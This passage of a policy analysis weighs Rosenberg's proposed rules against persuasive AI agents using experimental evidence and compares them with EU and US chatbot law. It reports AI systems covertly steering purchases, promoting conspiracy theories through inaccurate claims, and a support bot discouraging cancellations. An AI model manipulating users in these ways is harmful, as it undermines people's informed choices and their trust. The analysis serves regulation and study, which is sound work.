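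Choosing a free e-book is very different from buying a car, however. At the end of the study, participants could swap their book for a dollar, and only 30% to 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbot changed which book people picked without making them value it more. It could therefore steer a choice between similar products, but it may not be able to sell someone a product they didn't want.

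### Does disclosure protect people?

Identity disclosure does little to make people resist an AI's arguments. In *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, Hedrih (2026) reports on an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read policy messages labeled as written by an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not change how persuasive the messages were.

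Disclosure may even backfire in conversation by making people easier to persuade. Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026) describes experiments on small matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking with another person. Participants who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing no point in trying to convince a machine whose position they regard as fixed. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* similarly reports that people were more open to an opposing message when they thought an AI had written it.

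The evidence on purpose disclosure is more mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that companies or others can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in political attitudes by about 48%. In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the AI would argue for, which is very close to Rosenberg's demand that agents state their objectives at the start. This added disclosure gave no significant extra protection.

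Costello and colleagues tested an announcement of purpose by itself. They told 132 believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to change their minds, and it was still about as persuasive as before. In the bookshop, too, labels and a warning lowered the sponsored share only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop.

These results could both be explained if people become more careful when they learn that an AI's information may be slanted, and knowing its goal adds little. The subject may also matter. Orchinik and Rand point out that contested political issues usually have reasonable arguments on both sides, and that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. Either way, Rosenberg's wording doesn't warn people that the information may be slanted, which seems to be the most useful part of the warning.

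### The loop itself

None of these experiments directly tests the mechanism at the center of Rosenberg's case. A direct test would compare an agent that adjusts to the participant's replies with one that sends comparable messages without seeing the replies, while holding the facts and message length constant.

*Levers* came closest to testing the controller Rosenberg describes, though the system's only input from the person was text. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict, from the dialogue so far, how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open-source models but only about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The open-source models also made more factual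 claims when the system chose their replies, so their gain may have come partly from the extra information.

None of these agents used a camera or microphone to read emotions, although emotion sensing is prominent in Rosenberg's writing. The nearest evidence is about the agent's own voice. The Russian newspaper Век, in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), reports on a study in which an AI telephoned about 4,300 Americans to argue about politics. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. This finding doesn't show whether an agent becomes more persuasive by detecting irritation or doubt in the listener's voice.

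Some indirect evidence suggests that emotional skill matters less than he expects. In the *Levers* experiments, an agent told to use deep canvassing, a technique built on listening and sharing experiences, persuaded people less than one told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite studies by other researchers in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and skilled, nonjudgmental listening by a human did not make a video conversation more persuasive. But none of these studies used sensors, such as those that track blood flow in the face, so Rosenberg could still be right about them.

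### What this means for each rule

The ban on conversational advertising has the best support. Showing sponsored books first in a chat made no significant difference, while letting the chatbot promote them more than doubled their share. This suggests that a law could stop most of the effect by keeping advertisements out of the agent's answers, while still allowing labeled ones beside the conversation. The evidence for covert influence is strong for upselling but weak for propaganda, which is awkward for Rosenberg because he regards upselling as a minor harm and propaganda as the serious one.

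The ban on feedback loops is harder to defend on this evidence. An agent could obey it by never adjusting to anyone's reactions and still present a long, well-chosen set of facts, which seems to account for most of AI's persuasive power. Skladany's plan to keep research on human weaknesses out of training data wouldn't prevent this either. The ban may still be wise as a precaution against emotion sensing, but lawmakers would be acting before the evidence exists.

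Rosenberg's broad limit on personal data would sacrifice a lot of usefulness to prevent what looks like a small effect. His narrow ban on persuasion profiles would sacrifice less and targets the kind of data these experiments didn't test, so it remains a reasonable precaution.

Identity disclosure does not seem to reduce persuasion, so it needs a different justification, such as a person's right to know what they are talking with. Purpose disclosure is worth keeping, preferably with a plain warning that the agent may be giving only one side. But it can't replace the advertising ban, since most shoppers who saw the labels and the warning still chose a sponsored book.

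The experiments also suggest a duty of accuracy, which is missing from Rosenberg's lists. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, but instructing it to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theories. Such a rule would cover the agents' factual claims, which are the source of most of their persuasive power. It would not stop a sales agent from saying only true things while failing to mention a cheaper model.

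## Have lawmakers or other bodies taken up his proposals?

No government has adopted Rosenberg's ban on feedback loops. Several laws resemble his other proposals, but the oldest of these laws predate his campaign. California passed a law against deceptive bots in 2018, and the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, eight months before his first column on regulation. The best-documented case of an official body considering his rules is in Australia.

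### The Australian white paper and other channels

In May 2023 Standards Australia, the non-government organization that develops the country's technical standards, published *The Metaverse and Standards* (Wallace and Rosenberg, 2023), a white paper with four authors, including Rosenberg. The federal industry department supported the paper. Rosenberg took part as chief scientist of the Responsible Metaverse Alliance, an advocacy group that the lead author, Catriona Wallace, had founded.

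The paper turns his rules into four "immersive rights". Three restate demands from his other papers: the right to experiential authenticity (distinct virtual spokespeople and advertisements), the right to behavioral privacy (no stored behavioral data) and the right to human agency (a ban or tight limits on feedback loops). The fourth, the right to emotional privacy, would bar software from reading emotions from signals that people can't perceive in each other, such as vital signs.

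The launch announcement, Standards Australia's *Metaverse risks & consumer safety requirements highlighted in new whitepaper* (2023), listed all four rights and promised an expert committee. Standards Australia (2025) later published AS 5402:2025, a standard on children's safety in the metaverse. Its announcement of the standard discussed bullying, grooming and identity theft but did not mention the white paper or feedback loops. The white paper may have helped start this work, since it described child safety as possibly the most important area for standards. However, it mainly recommended a standard against targeted manipulation, and the 2025 standard is guidance for industry and families rather than law.

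Rosenberg has also presented his ideas in an interview with a regulator, a film and a legal encyclopedia, but none of these is known to have led to a rule. In December 2022 Guernsey's data protection authority (ODPA) interviewed him for Project Bijou, its program to change how people think about personal data. In the transcript, *Real guardrails in immersive technologies*, he argues that governments should regulate the metaverse before its business models settle, because they waited ten years too long with social media. The authority's communications officer agreed that regulation should be part of how technology develops. Rosenberg followed this with the film *Privacy Lost* and, in 2025, a three-page entry on the AI manipulation problem for the *Elgar Concise Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. The entry makes his term easier for lawyers to find, but he wrote it himself,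 so it doesn't show that legal scholars have accepted his account of the problem.

No known committee report, sponsor's statement or regulator's guidance credits Rosenberg with a rule. Statutes rarely name the people who inspired them, and he may have influenced officials in private, but the public record supports only the claim that he has advised policymakers, not that he has shaped their laws.

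### What the European Union bans

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation comes closest to his central proposal. According to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The techniques must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

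Because the ban includes the word "effect", it could cover the support bot that learns by itself to discourage cancellations, which Rosenberg's wording might miss. The bot's owner could still argue that a technique nobody chose is not "purposefully" manipulative.

The harm condition excludes most of his commercial examples. The European Commission's guidelines, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), place applications unlikely to cause significant harm outside the ban in principle. Under *Recital 29* of the Act, common advertising practices that comply with the law are not manipulative in themselves. The simulated couple in Rosenberg's coffeehouse example are deceptive, but a man who buys a decent car at the usual price because of them has probably not suffered significant harm.

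The Commission also distinguishes manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions if it discloses the system's objectives and how it works. Disclosing an agent's purpose can therefore help make it lawful in the EU, but would not help under Rosenberg's proposed ban.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. About a year after it took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

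The Act is stricter about emotion recognition in some settings. According to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, it bans such systems in workplaces and education and classes them as high-risk elsewhere. High-risk systems will have to meet requirements on documentation, testing and human oversight from December 2027. The EU postponed these requirements from August 2026 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. A store's agent may therefore still read a customer's face, but since 2 August 2026 the company using it has had to tell the customer. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data such as faces and voices, so its emotion recognition rules do not cover an agent that detects irritation in typed words.

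### Telling people they are dealing with AI

EU law now includes most of Rosenberg's identity disclosure rule. The current text of *Article 50*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty began on 2 August 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray's guide, *You talkin' to me*, explains that the Omnibus delayed only one part of the article, the marking of content generated by older systems.

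The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the duty to disclose that a system is an AI as covering chatbots, voice assistants, companions and avatars in virtual reality. A notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". For voice systems, the Commission suggests reminders during long conversations, particularly when the system's role changes. This resembles Rosenberg's proposed warning when an assistant switches to promotion, but the reminder tells users that the system is an AI, not that it has started to sell something.

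The guidelines also come close to requiring purpose disclosure. The Commission says that AI agents must disclose the person "on whose behalf they are acting", and gives accountability for the agents' actions as its reason. Its examples are agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts and buy things. Rosenberg also wants agents to disclose what they are trying to achieve. The Commission's rule works well when an agent phones a restaurant for its owner, but less well for a shopping assistant that a sponsor has paid to influence, because the provider can say that the assistant is acting for the shopper.

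Rosenberg's complaint in the CEPA article that the draft Act overlooked conversational AI was only partly fair. The draft did not use the term, but the Commission's 2021 proposal already required that people be told when they were interacting with an AI system. In June 2023 the European Parliament had also voted to extend the proposed ban on subliminal techniques to manipulative and deceptive ones. His complaint that the draft ignored the special danger of real-time persuasion was stronger, and the final Act still has no rule about an agent adjusting its arguments to a person's replies.

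### American chatbot laws

California's 2018 law, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or a vote. The law covers the two kinds of persuasion Rosenberg mentions most, but it addresses only bots that pose as humans. A company can comply by disclosing the bot, which may still adapt its sales pitch.

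More recent state laws mainly cover companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a notice when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and lets injured users sue. The public broadcaster WSKG (2025) reported that New York would require similar disclaimers, as well as referrals to crisis hotlines for users who express suicidal thoughts. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* gives the starting date as 5 November 2025.

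New York went much further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill to protect minors. The text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to anyone under 18. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Several of the features resemble tactics that Rosenberg describes:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human or has human emotions
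- making emotional appeals or flattering the user
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using health or other personal information that the user disclosed more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session

The last of these comes closest to a ban on persuasion profiles, and it is broader in one way, because it applies even if the company has no persuasive purpose. The drawback is that if a 17-year-old asked a chatbot to help him stop vaping, the next day it could not use what he had said about his cravings. The law has no exception like Rosenberg's for requested help with health.

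The law applies to any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", not only to companions. But it exempts customer service and product information bots that cannot discuss anything else. The carmaker's sales agent could therefore flatter a teenager and remember her worries about money, as long as it talked only about cars. New York's legislators were mainly trying to prevent unhealthy attachment, which explains why they restricted simulated friendship but not selling.

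Adults can still use chatbots with all twelve features once the company has checked their age. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, House Bill 452, is the closest match to his proposed ban on feedback loops, though it covers only one type of product. It requires a chatbot that advertises during a conversation to label the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. The company also may not use what a user says to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. The law protects adults as well as children, and courts can apply these limits without having to define persuasion.

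### Measures without a counterpart

| Rosenberg's measure | European Union | US states discussed here |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on persuasive feedback loops | Only for manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm | No general ban; Utah bars tailored advertising by mental health chatbots |
| Ban on conversational advertising | None | None |
| Limits on emotion sensing | Ban at work and in education; notice elsewhere | No general limit in the chatbot laws |
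| Ban on persuasion profiles | No specific ban; general data protection law applies | New York limits the reuse of minors' personal disclosures from January 2027 |
| Identity disclosure | In force since August 2026 | In force for companions in California and New York, and for some deceptive bots in California |
| Purpose disclosure | Partial, through Commission guidance and consumer law | Partial, through consumer law |

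The largest gap, in the first row, is that an agent is allowed to watch how an adult reacts and keep changing its argument until the adult agrees, as long as it openly identifies itself as an AI and breaks no other law. No government discussed here has banned conversational advertising in general either.

Older consumer law fills part of the gap in purpose disclosure. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits paid promotion disguised as editorial content, and the US Federal Trade Commission treats advertisements that hide their commercial nature as deceptive. Regulators could probably use these rules against the coffeehouse couple. States have also begun using consumer law against chatbots. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived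 adults.

In the advertising they have introduced so far, companies have mostly avoided the kind of sales agent Rosenberg describes. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, placing them below the answers and selecting them partly by the topic of the conversation. It said it would not sell users' conversations to advertisers. Anthropic said the same month that it would keep advertisements out of its Claude chatbot. Meta has gone further in using data from conversations. In December 2025 it began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not initially in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. It said it would exclude conversations about subjects such as religion, health and politics.

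Meta's system fits the definition of a feedback loop, but it runs across two products: the chatbot collects information about what a person wants, and the feed shows the advertisement later. A ban on agents that pitch products would not cover it, but a version of Utah's rule for all chatbots would stop it, because companies could no longer use what people told an assistant to choose which advertisements to show them.

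### Free speech and the case for narrower rules

The US Constitution is a serious obstacle to Rosenberg's ban. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing. Sales representatives had used these records to tailor pitches to each doctor. The state argued, among other things, that the practice influenced what doctors prescribed, but the majority held that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. Rosenberg gives a very similar example, in which an AI agent talks a family doctor into prescribing a new drug.

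A state could reply that an AI system is not a speaker, or that the state is regulating a technical process rather than a message. Courts have not settled the first argument. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a companion chatbot's output as protected speech. But companies and campaigns have their own speech rights, however courts rule on chatbots. The second argument resembles Vermont's failed claim that it was only regulating the sale and use of data.

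Some of his rules would face more legal difficulty than others. The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, and courts generally let governments require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising. That favors identity disclosure and sponsor labels. A restriction on truthful advertising must directly advance a substantial public interest without going much further than necessary. The bookshop experiment would help a legislature defend limits on conversational advertising, but not a ban on feedback loops. Political persuasion gets the strongest protection, so the propaganda that worries Rosenberg most is the hardest for an American legislature to restrict.

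European lawmakers have more freedom to restrict advertising, but they also have to decide how broad a rule should be. The objections to New York's law show why this is difficult. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the state's Business Council called the definition of a chatbot too broad and warned that the bill would effectively cut minors off from essential tools. The objection has some force, because a company unsure whether its homework helper "flatters" pupils may exclude them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by Levy, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Drawing that line is also the main difficulty with Rosenberg's ban, and it arises here even though the law covers only children.

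Supporters can reply that New York let its attorney general write detailed regulations, and that the exemptions protect ordinary business tools. Another drawback is that adults who want an unrestricted chatbot will have to go through an age check, even though the law is not meant to protect them. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to check a user's age, including one that does not rely on government identification, and must delete the data afterwards.

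Narrower rules such as Utah's avoid many of these problems, but under *Sorrell* they can be more vulnerable in court. The Court objected that Vermont had singled out marketing while allowing others to use the same records, and it suggested that a general privacy law with few exceptions would be a different case. A ban that applied only to storing persuasion profiles for advertising could fail for the same reason. Limiting the storage of sensitive conversations for any purpose might be legally safer, though it would make assistants less useful.
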